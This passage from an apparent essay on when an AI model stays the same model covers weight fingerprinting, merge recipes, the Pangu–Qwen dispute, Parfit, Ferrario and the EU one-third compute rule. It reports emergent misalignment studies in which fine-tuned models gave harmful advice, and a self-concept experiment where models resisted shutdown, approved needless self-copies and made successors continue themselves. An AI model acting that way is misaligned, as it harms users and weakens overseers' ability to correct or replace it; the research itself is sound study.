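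Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models whose parents were known from official documents. It picked the right parent every time, with a probability of at least 0.943. In 107 comparisons with wrong parents, the probability never exceeded 0.660. But even if those comparisons were independent, finding no errors in 107 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.8%. On a site with millions of models, a much lower rate could still lead to many false accusations.

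### Recovering the recipe of a merge

The same samples can show how much each parent contributed to a merge. Most merging methods combine the parents' weights in a weighted sum, at least approximately, so the same proportions hold for any sample of those weights. If y is the merged model's sample and x₀, x₁ and so on are those of the candidate parents, the program looks for shares that add up to 1 and come closest to

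y = α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

Fitting this directly gives unreliable results, because models from one family have such similar weights that many combinations fit almost equally well. But the shares add up to 1, so the program can subtract a shared base x₀ from everything:

y − x₀ = α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

The terms in brackets are task vectors, which are usually close to perpendicular and therefore much easier to tell apart. In the three-weight example, subtracting Wren-Instruct from Wren-Duo leaves (0.2, 0.3, 0.1). The contracts vector is (0.4, 0, −0.2) and the Spanish vector is (0, 0.6, 0.4). Adding half of each gives exactly (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), so each specialist contributed half and Wren-Instruct's own share is zero.

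Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on Monarch-7B, a merge of three models whose published shares are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The program estimated the shares at 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose maker had varied the shares from layer to layer, the estimates for the attention layers had a correlation of 0.999 with the published pattern.

To decide whether a model is a merge at all, the program calculates how much better the mixture fits than any one parent:

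gain = 1 − (error of the mixture / error of the best single parent).

An exact merge scores near 1. An ordinary fine-tuned model that isn't a merge can score about 0.25, because adding a second candidate nearly always improves the fit a little. The program therefore requires a score of at least 0.30. Monarch-7B scored 0.219, so the program labeled the result ambiguous even though it had recovered the right proportions.

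The investigator also has to include the right candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tuned descendant of Monarch-7B, and the program assigned it entirely to Monarch when Monarch was on the list. When the list included AlphaMonarch's grandparents but not Monarch, the program gave one of them a share of 0.44. That number reflected real ancestry, but nobody had used that share in a merge.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

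In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured the spread of the weights in four kinds of attention matrix, layer by layer, and compared the resulting curves. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9.

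Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of its weights. Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen by converting it into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further. They found a similar match between Qwen1.5-MoE and the smaller Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled to make it.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. It said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and called it the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Huawei also acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had properly licensed and marked (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*).

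HonestAGI also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code (zhangxinyue, 2025). The notice suggests that Huawei reused code, but a developer can reuse code and still train the weights from scratch. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* describes an anonymous employee's separate allegation that Huawei had used other companies' models.

The correlation is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove descent. Each curve has only one point per layer, and two curves that change smoothly with depth can correlate strongly by chance. Twelve models are also a small sample for deciding what is normal.

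The dispute remains unresolved. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to rerun it. DIGITIMES reported that the departure of the lab's director had renewed attention to the controversy. Huawei's training records could settle the dispute, and independent researchers could make a stronger case either way by testing the published weights with several methods.

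### Reconstructing a whole family

Even a perfect match between two models doesn't show which came first. This matters because someone could take credit for a model by presenting one of its relatives as its parent, as Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*.

Ogawa and colleagues try to recover both the links and their direction without looking at the weights. They use the fact that fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable, and that a child inherits much of this increase. For each task, they calculate

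δ(f → m) = average log-probability under m − average log-probability under f,

where f is a possible parent of m and the averages cover the answers to that task. Suppose someone fine-tunes Wren-Contracts on leases to make Wren-Leases. Compared with Wren-Contracts, the new model might improve by 0.8 on leases and stay the same on contracts. Compared with Wren-Instruct, it might improve by 0.8 on leases and 0.5 on contracts.

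Only one task should improve between a parent and its child, so Ogawa and colleagues score each possible link as the largest improvement minus either the second-largest improvement or the largest decline, whichever is bigger. Wren-Contracts scores 0.8 as the parent of Wren-Leases, and Wren-Instruct scores 0.3. Reversing the true link, so that Wren-Leases is the parent of Wren-Contracts, gives −0.8 because the lease skill would disappear. Their main method, TRACE-Edge, then finds the tree with the highest total score.

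TRACE-Edge was tested on 25 family trees of seven or nine models each, and was given the root of each tree. It found the right parent 74% of the time when it used the training examples, and 56% with new examples of the same tasks. A method based on the similarity of the models' outputs got 62% and 51%. Guessing that every model came directly from the root would have been right 32% of the time.

With new examples, the main problem was that traces of earlier training faded. The models still gave higher probabilities to answers for their own latest task in 25 of 32 cases, but to answers for their ancestors' tasks in only 11 of 24. A simple comparison of weights still recovered every family link in all the trees, even though much of what the ancestors had learned no longer showed in the answers.

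The experiment was easier than most real investigations. Ogawa and colleagues knew every training task and had every member of each family, and they left out merges because a model with two parents doesn't fit in a tree.

### One parent with many children

Descent can't be identity in the strict sense, because a line of descent can branch. If Wren-Contracts and Wren-Spanish were each identical to Wren-Instruct, they would be identical to each other, but they have different weights and different skills.

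The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a human version of this problem in *Personal Identity* (1971). He imagined that surgeons divide his brain and put each half in a new body. Both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. He can't be identical to both, because they are two people, and there is no good reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, we would probably say that Parfit had survived. He asked how a double success could be a failure, and concluded that what matters in survival doesn't require identity.

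A defender of descent could say that a later model is the same as an earlier one only if it is the sole descendant. But then Wren-Contracts would stop being Wren as soon as the university group trained Wren-Spanish, even though nothing about Wren-Contracts had changed. Also, unlike Parfit's patient, the original model usually still exists. Wren-Instruct is still on its developer's page, and that unchanged file is a better candidate for being Wren-Instruct than any of its descendants.

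### One child with several parents

Merging creates the opposite problem. If Wren-Duo were identical to both of its parents, the parents would have to be identical to each other. Choosing the parent that contributed more doesn't help, because each contributed half.

Parfit also imagined fusing with someone whose tastes and opinions differed from his. Compatible traits could exist side by side, so if one person liked Palladio and the other liked Giotto, the fused person would like both. Opposing traits would weaken or cancel out, so a Labour voter who fused with a Conservative would become a floating voter. The three-weight Wren-Duo works much the same way, since it keeps part of each parent's separate changes, while their opposing changes to the third weight partly cancel.

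Parfit holds that the relation that matters can hold to different degrees, while identity cannot. A merged model's ancestry also comes in degrees, and after enough merges an ancestor's share can be tiny. If any share were enough to make a model the same model as its ancestor, a model that was 1/512 Wren would count as Wren.

Parfit also imagined beings that fuse every autumn and divide every spring. Chains of continuity would soon link all of them, so he proposed relying on direct psychological connections, which can weaken over time. Similarly, Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly every model on Hugging Face could end up in one connected family. Knowing that two models were related would then tell us very little.

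The best remaining version of the view treats "Wren" as a family name. Wren-Contracts, Wren-Spanish and Wren-Duo all belong to the Wren family without being the same model. This avoids the contradictions, but it gives up the claim that descent makes two models the same model.

### When a fingerprint outlasts the behaviour

Family membership can be a poor guide to what a model does. Researchers look for fingerprints in the features that further training changes least, so a good fingerprint can miss what the training did change. Nous-Hermes is an assistant fine-tuned from Llama 2, but modelDNA misclassified it as a quantized copy because the weights had changed so little. Llemma was trained on a further 700 billion tokens to specialise in mathematics, yet it still had an AttnDiff score of 0.986 against Llama 2. Even fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour well outside that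 task.

A weight fingerprint can also disappear while the model's behaviour stays the same. Reordering a network's units leaves every output unchanged but can make a direct comparison of the weights fail. A model distilled from the original may behave much like it without having any of its weights, so a weight fingerprint can't detect the connection.

If the start-up found that its tool descended from Wren-Instruct, it would know which published safety tests to look up and which inherited weaknesses to check for first. It would still have to run those tests on the tool, and ancestry alone would not determine who is legally responsible if the tool misreads a lease.

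## The view that a model is what it does

A tenant who uses the start-up's lease tool never sees its weights or their history. If the start-up replaced Wren-Duo with an unrelated model that answered just as well, she would have no reason to think her tool had changed. She would notice a change if the start-up kept Wren-Duo but fine-tuned it until it refused half her questions. The behavioural view holds that she is right in both cases, since a model is what it does and its ancestry matters only because it helps explain its behaviour.

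"What it does" could mean the job a system performs, its general conduct, or the character it presents.

### The same job, done equally well

The most exact version of the view is about the job a system does. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, starts from an old doubt about artefacts. Many philosophers hold that ships and chairs have no clear conditions for remaining the same thing, because people can take them apart and replace their parts. If an AI system had to keep the same parts to remain the same system, it would cease to exist whenever its developer retrained it, but Ferrario regards retraining as part of the nature of such systems.

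He adapts a theory by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, who identify an artefact by its function, the principle on which it works, and the usual arrangement of its parts. An aeroplane and a rocket both fly, but they work on different principles. AI systems seldom have a usual arrangement, so Ferrario relies on trustworthiness instead. Designers commit a system to certain capabilities, such as "maintain accuracy above 90%", and he calls these commitments contracts. A number τ expresses how well the system is meeting all its contracts at a given time. The system at time t₁ is the same as the system at time t₂ if and only if:

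- it has the same function at both times;
- it has the same contracts at both times; and
- τ(t₁) = τ(t₂).

Two systems can meet these conditions without using the same model. In one of Ferrario's examples, two parcel-sorting machines use different deep learning models but have the same contracts and meet them equally well. He concludes that they are identical as sorting machines, and adds that the managers, who know what each one costs, find this hard to accept. In another, a company adapts its assistant for a country with stricter rules by fine-tuning it and adding a contract on user safety. The contracts now differ, so there are two systems, even though the chief executive calls the second "just another version".

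This fits the way people talk about services. The lease tool could survive the replacement of Wren-Duo if it still answered questions about leases as well as before, but that would not mean that Wren-Duo had survived. Ferrario treats a trained model as one part of an AI system, so his criterion applies to the tool and doesn't settle when one model is the same as another.

The result also depends on how someone describes the function. The description "answer questions about leases" allows any model, but Ferrario permits more detailed descriptions, including ones that specify the type and size of the neural network. If the start-up described its tool that way, replacing the model could mean it was no longer the same tool.

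### Ceasing to exist and coming back

Ferrario illustrates τ with a system whose only contract is to keep its accuracy at 90% or more. The level is 1 if it does so, 0.5 if accuracy is at least 70% but below 90%, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the lease tool scores 92% in May, a change in the law lowers its score to 85% in June, and retraining raises it to 93% in July. Its levels are then 1, 0.5 and 1. Under the three conditions, the July tool is the same tool as the one in May but the June tool is not, so the tool stops existing in June and exists again in July.

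Ferrario denies that systems flicker in and out of existence in this way. He argues that we can define τ so that small changes in performance don't affect it. But if τ sorts scores into bands, the bands have edges. With an edge at 90%, a fall from 90.1% to 89.9% would end the tool, while a fall from 99% to 91% would not. A tolerance of three points would avoid the edges, but then a score of 90 would match 92 and 92 would match 94, while 90 would not match 94. Identity can't work like that, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Ferrario sees this difficulty, so he requires equal levels.

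In his other reply, Ferrario compares losing trustworthiness to taking a watch apart. If someone reassembles the gears, he says, the result is a different watch. He makes a similar claim about a fitness app that a bug had made less trustworthy. Engineers replaced its model and restored its original level of trustworthiness, but Ferrario says the app "did not persist". Under his formula it did persist, because the formula compares only two moments, and the app has the same function, contracts and level of trustworthiness at both.

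Elsewhere he says that his criteria rely on a continuous path between the two times. If that means the level must never drop, the verdict on the app follows, but one bad afternoon would also destroy a system permanently, whereas most of us think a watch survives a trip to the repairer. Improvement would destroy a system too, since a tool that rose from 85% to 92% would also change its level.

The criterion makes more sense as a test of whether one system can replace another than as a test of whether they are the same system. Two sorting machines can be interchangeable in the morning, differ in the afternoon, and become interchangeable again after a repair, but they are two machines the whole time.

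### Habits that change while knowledge stays

A lease tool could keep its accuracy and still behave like a different assistant. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers miss such changes when they measure forgetting by factual accuracy. They took seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 80 billion weights, and trained them further on legal or medical material. They compared each further-trained model with its original on 28 benchmarks, which covered what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions.

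The table shows some results after supervised fine-tuning on legal material, as percentage changes from the original model.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the points an answer needs | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Verbosity | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |
| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |

Factual knowledge and skills changed less, falling by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma. The models also refused more often when a request left out necessary information, with compliance falling by 17.5% in Llama and 54.9% in Gemma. Qwen changed least in the table. But after legal training, the 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 16.4% lower on multilingual tests, though slightly higher on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following. A law firm that checked only the standard tests would have missed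 the multilingual drop, which mattered to its Spanish-speaking clients.

The size of the decline depended heavily on the training method. In a controlled comparison, the average decline was 12.7% after SFT and 2.7% after DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers marked better and worse. When Thede and colleagues applied DPO to the Llama models after SFT, coverage rose from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it, and the loss in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. On the behavioural view, SFT made these models less like the originals, and DPO then reversed most of that change. Thede and colleagues warn, however, that a recovered score might reflect padding or rigid patterns of response.

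They also found that many models whose habits changed a lot still performed steadily when prompted well. Someone who identifies a model with its behaviour therefore has to choose between what it does by default and what it can do when prompted well, because training can change one without changing the other. Either choice leaves open whether a change made the model better or worse. As Thede and colleagues acknowledge, shorter answers may be worse for a tenant and better for a lawyer.

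### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

The behavioural view is most persuasive when a small amount of training changes a model's behaviour almost everywhere. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully or deceptively far beyond that task.

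The apparent purpose of the training examples affects how much broad misalignment they cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

Domingues and colleagues tested how general the effect is by fine-tuning eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. To compare behaviours that were already common with ones that were rare, they divided each increase by the room left for it:

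Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before),

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If deceptive answers rise from 50% to 70%, Δ is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if every answer becomes bad.

Averaged over datasets and behaviours, Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size did not explain the differences. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the changes, not fine-tuning in general. Some of Ministral's score may reflect damage to its abilities, which fell by nearly seven points. Qwen3.8's result may be near zero because the LoRA adapter reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, and other language models judged the answers.

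In all these cases the lineage is clear, and a weight fingerprint should match easily. But someone who trusted the original assistant would have good reason not to trust the one this training produced.

Work on the models' internal activity complicates this argument. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that existed before the harmful fine-tuning. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Strengthening them in the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Evidently, the original model could already produce the bad character, and fine-tuning made it the default. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity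 before fine-tuning could predict how it would score on individual questions afterward. If "what a model does" includes what it could easily be made to do, the original and fine-tuned models are more alike than their answers suggest.

A model can also lose good conduct more than once. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They tested it along the way with eight harmless questions, sampling 50 answers to each. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice seemed to have no effect. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, much of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They conclude that the evidence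 for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier studies claimed.

If good conduct is what makes this model the one its developer released, then that model stopped existing, came back and stopped existing again within a few thousand training examples. It seems more natural to say that one model behaved badly, then well, then badly. People's conduct can also change greatly without anyone thinking they have become a different person.

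### Models trained to say what they are

Another way to find out what a model is might be to ask it. The trouble is that training can change the answer. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether a new self-description changes anything else. They started with five open-weight models and trained five versions of each on 1,200 short dialogues. Each version learned to regard itself as one of the following:

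- its weights, so that any exact copy of them is itself and altered weights are someone else;
- an instance, meaning one running process and its current conversation;
- a family, meaning the whole line of checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and successors;
- a goal, so that any system pursuing the same objective is itself;
- its preferences, so that any system with the same dispositions is itself.

The dialogues explained what "I" refers to and when it ends. Hao and Ho removed from them anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value, so the models could not have learned from the dialogues that survival is good.

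Each version then considered proposals to end one of these things, for example by replacing its weights and deleting every copy of the old ones. Hao and Ho report that every version refused to lose what it identified with more often than the untrained model did. They give increases of 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for instance, 27 for family, 8 for goal and 24 for preferences. Their results for the individual models do not support this comparison. Averaging those results over the five models gives these refusal rates, in percent:

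| What the proposal would end | Untrained models | Version that identifies with it | Average of the other four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53 | 71 | 24 |
| Instance | 29 | 62 | 7 |
| Family | 39 | 82 | 58 |
| Goal | 69 | 69 | 62 |
| Preferences | 97 | 91 | 67 |

The weights, instance and family versions refused more often than the untrained models. The goal version refused equally often, and the preference version slightly less. The published increases are close to the differences between the last two columns, so they apparently compare each version with the other trained versions. That comparison still shows that self-descriptions matter, since each version protected its own attribute more than the other versions did. But for goals and preferences, training mostly preserved resistance that other self-descriptions weakened, and did not add any. The figures for untrained models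 are rough, because one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, gave a clear decision on replacing its weights in only 9 of 64 attempts.

The training had a clearer effect on how the models treated copies. When told about another deployment identical to their own, untrained models almost never described it as themselves. The preference version did so 83% of the time, the goal version 80%, the weights version 70% and the family version 39%. The instance version never did. The weights version approved its own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over its work, compared with 18% if the replacement was an unrelated model. Untrained models slightly favored the unrelated model, approving 58% of the time, compared with 47% for the identical copy.

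All the versions except the instance version also approved making an unnecessary copy of themselves in 42% to 53% of cases on average, compared with 15% for untrained models. In Gemma, however, approval fell from 69% to 12% or less. When asked to configure a successor, untrained models almost always chose one that would take instructions from the operator. The family, goal and preference versions made the successor a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time. Hao and Ho describe this as acting against the operator's instruction, but the scenario left the choice to the model and did not mention what the operator wanted.

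These were choices between fixed options in imaginary situations, and each version had only one training run. The results show that a model can draw practical conclusions from a description of itself, but not that it has a self to protect. Hao and Ho take no position on that question.

The experiment is also a reason not to settle the question of identity by asking the model. After 150 training steps, versions of the same base gave incompatible accounts of what they could survive. Under the weights version's rule, the training that taught it the rule made it a different individual from its base, and the next round of fine-tuning will end it. The family version's account resembles the view that identity depends on descent, the preference version's resembles the view that it depends on behaviour, and a developer could train a model to agree with either view.

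### An agent that lost its name

A character can also disappear without any training. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated Paul, an always-on personal agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Paul's name and background came from the system prompt, the text an operator's software places before a conversation. In February 2026, after a series of automatic check-ins, the agent stopped answering as Paul and began referring to Paul as someone else.

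The agent failed because faulty software supplied Paul's description at the start of a session but left it out whenever the session resumed. The model could still read the earlier conversation. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated check-ins had displaced the character, but the agent never failed in 46 tests with the full system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation.

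In the main experiment, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions without the description and in none of 20 with it. It spoke of Paul as someone else, did not realise that the user was writing to it, or sent the code meant for a check-in. One check-in was enough to cause the failure, and fifteen made it no more likely. Restoring the description prevented the failure in all ten sessions that tested this. But after a conversation with a person that contained many references to Paul's character, the agent continued as Paul in all 20 sessions without the description.

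Some failures would have been hard for a user to recognise. The delivery software stripped check-in codes from messages, so the user would have received nothing in place of 9 of the 37 failed replies. Other failures could pass for normal conversation. In 13 of the 37 sessions, the agent resumed ordinary conversation when the user objected. In a further test, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had recovered in this way, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 identified itself primarily as Paul, and the other 17 identified themselves as Claude. All 17 agents that still had the description identified themselves primarily as Paul.

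Fraile Navarro devised this scoring method after coders disagreed about replies that mentioned both names. The method planned in advance gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the difference does not depend on the change in scoring. The study covers one model and one software system, and an answer to a question about identity is not evidence of experience.

Paul's disappearance is a real change for the person who relied on Paul. But the weights stayed the same, and it would be strange to call Claude Opus 4.5 a different model because a program omitted some text. Paul was an agent made up of a model, a description and a history of conversation. Behaviour may be a good guide to whether that agent is still present but a poor guide to whether the model has changed.

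### One model under many prompts

A defender can reply that a model is its whole pattern of responses rather than its behaviour on one occasion. This pattern is the probability the model would assign to every possible answer after every possible prompt. On this account, Claude with Paul's description and Claude without it are the same model responding to different inputs. A copy with reordered units is also the same model.

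Requiring identical behavior is too strict to be useful, because almost any fine-tuning changes some output probabilities, and so does storing the weights less precisely. Anyone who defends this view therefore has to accept a close match and choose which prompts to measure it on.

Suppose Wren-Instruct and Wren-Contracts give equivalent answers to 98% of everyday questions and 50% of contract questions. For someone who asks about contracts 5% of the time, the two models agree on 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 98%, or about 96% of questions. For a lawyer who asks about contracts 90% of the time, they agree on only about 55%. The models are the same in both calculations, so we can't determine which mix of questions to use from the models alone.

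Models that score the same on a small set of prompts can also differ greatly in other behaviour. Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight open-ended questions and report one overall rate. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on those questions, but their Δ for discrimination was 0.18.

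Like small losses of ability, small differences in behaviour can add up over a long chain. Suppose each developer's model gives the same answer as its predecessor 95% of the time. If the changes are independent and no answer changes back, the twentieth model will agree with the original on about 36% of questions (0.95²⁰). Ferrario avoided this problem by requiring equal levels, but that requirement creates sharp boundaries.

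### Unrelated models that behave alike

A model with none of Wren's weights could match Wren on every test anyone runs. Training can also make separate models more alike. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites earlier work that found similar internal directions associated with misalignment in independently fine-tuned models. In the self-concept experiment, the five base models differed in design and behaviour, but Hao and Ho report that a trained version favoured its own attribute, as predicted, in 72 of 75 comparisons. Similar behaviour may therefore reflect similar training and be weak evidence of a shared past.

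A defender of the behavioural view can accept this and say that a perfect imitation of Wren is Wren. The tenant loses nothing by using it. But two models that give identical responses can react differently to further changes. A copy of Wren-Contracts with reordered units gives the same answers as the original but may not merge with Wren-Spanish. An imitation trained from scratch could also learn a new language more slowly than Wren, or forget more while learning it. People who plan to fine-tune or merge a model need to know these things, and they can't learn them from its current answers.

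Exact copies raise a different difficulty. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) states that if a description treats two descendants of a system as interchangeable, any rule that uses only that description to decide which one continues the system must give them the same status. Two copies of Wren-Duo running in different cities have the same pattern of responses, so behaviour can't show that one of them is the real continuation. The defender can reply that neither needs to be, just as no single copy of a novel needs to be the novel. On this reply, "Wren-Duo" names a type of model, and identifying which copy answered a particular tenant requires a separate record.

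A test could also combine behaviour with descent, so that a later model counts as Wren only if it behaves enough like Wren and does so because it inherited Wren's weights. Parfit's account of survival can include a similar requirement, that psychological continuity have the right kind of cause. The combined test would exclude an imitation trained from scratch, and it could exclude a descendant whose conduct had changed for the worse. Two copies of Wren would still both pass, and someone would have to choose the prompts and decide how much difference to allow.

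## When a changed model should count as a new one

People judge whether a changed model counts as a new one whenever they name a release, reuse an old test result or decide who has to document a model. Descent and behaviour can support different answers, as happened with two sets of models from Anthropic.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint with the same name, which finished in 6 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the newer checkpoint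 was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The doubled success rate is weak evidence of a change. If two equally able checkpoints succeeded nine times in 20 attempts between them, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, because the April checkpoint never finished it. A fair comparison also needs equal token budgets. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in April and expected a larger budget to raise the scores. Still, anyone who cited the April result in June as a fact about "Claude Mythos Preview" was citing a test of older weights.

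A developer can also offer one model under two names with different safeguards, as Anthropic reportedly does with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If so, a tester who measures what the model can do with the safeguards switched off learns about both products, but can infer little about how often one product refuses harmful requests from how often the other does.

### The European Union's one-third rule

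The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The duties include documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model takes on these duties. The European Commission gave its interpretation in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

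The Commission treats the original developer differently from everyone else. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and all later work by the developer, or by others on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to separate one model from the next. Under this definition, the two Mythos Preview checkpoints would count as one model unless Anthropic did a new large pretraining run between April and May.

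A developer may still have to retest a changed model that counts as the same model. The developer has to keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses "systemic risk", assess that risk throughout the model's life. A model poses systemic risk if its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

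An outsider becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the European Commission compares the computing used for training:

C_modification > ⅓ × C_original.

If the outsider cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. An outsider who exceeds the limit has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the outsider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

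The Commission based the limit on the amount of computing because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It made the limit relative because training a large model takes more computing than training a small one on the same amount of data. It also expects a modification above the limit to use a lot of data and to create risks that the original developer could not have foreseen. Few modifications today exceed the limit.

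The European Commission's guidelines treat using more than a third of the computing that trained the original model as an indicator that a modifier has become a provider, and the Commission still judges each case. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third, which readers could mistake for an exact boundary. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They also do not apply to liability law, so they would not determine who compensates a tenant if the lease tool gave her bad advice.

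### A fine-tune and a merge under the rule

For some large language models that use all their weights for every token, the European Commission offers a simple estimate of training computing:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose Wren is a model of this kind, and its developer trained its seven billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. That took about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the 10²³ at which the Commission normally considers a text model to be general-purpose.

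An outsider would reach the limit at 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 trillion tokens of further training. Training on the law firm's 10 million tokens of contracts used a millionth of the computing that went into training Wren, so the firm would need more than 330,000 such rounds to become a provider. If the firm had no way to estimate how much computing Wren's training used, the limit would fall to about 790 billion tokens, still far more than the firm used.

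Wren-Duo is harder to classify. Averaging two sets of seven billion weights takes about 14 billion operations, none of which is training. If the Commission counted only the hobbyist's own work, no merge could reach the limit. If it also counted the parents' fine-tuning, and the university group had used a billion tokens of Spanish, the total would be about 0.01% of Wren's original training. By that second count, merging Wren with a version that another company had trained on 4 trillion more tokens would exceed the limit, even though the merge took only minutes.

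The Commission counts the training behind merged weights when it decides whether a model's cumulative compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. It doesn't explain how to apply the one-third test to a merge, or whether to count the parents' shared pretraining once or twice. Suppose two parents share a base that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Counting the base twice would give 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and create a presumption of systemic risk for the merged model. Counting it once is more sensible, because the developer trained the base only once.

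Long chains of fine-tuning raise a similar problem. Suppose five companies fine-tune a model in turn, each using 30% as much compute as had gone into the model it received. If each company measures its compute against that total, none becomes a provider, although the final model has had 3.7 times as much training compute as the first. The Commission doesn't specify whether "original" means the first model in the chain or the one each company received.

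The result also depends on who does the training. If Wren's developer trained it on another 4 trillion tokens, Wren would remain the same model. If an unrelated company trained Wren on the same data and got identical weights, that company would probably become the provider of a modified model. The rule assigns duties to people and companies, so it can't serve as a general test of whether two models are the same.

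### What a compute threshold misses

A modification that uses little computing can greatly change a model's conduct. Fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of the original computing can cause emergent misalignment, and a new system prompt or a weaker safeguard can change conduct without any training. But a company could exceed the computing limit by training Wren on more of the same web text without changing its answers much.

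Imitation is also easy to miss. The European Commission's calculation of a model's cumulative compute excludes the compute used to train any model it imitates. A small model that learned from a much larger one could therefore have a low total and still behave much like the larger one.

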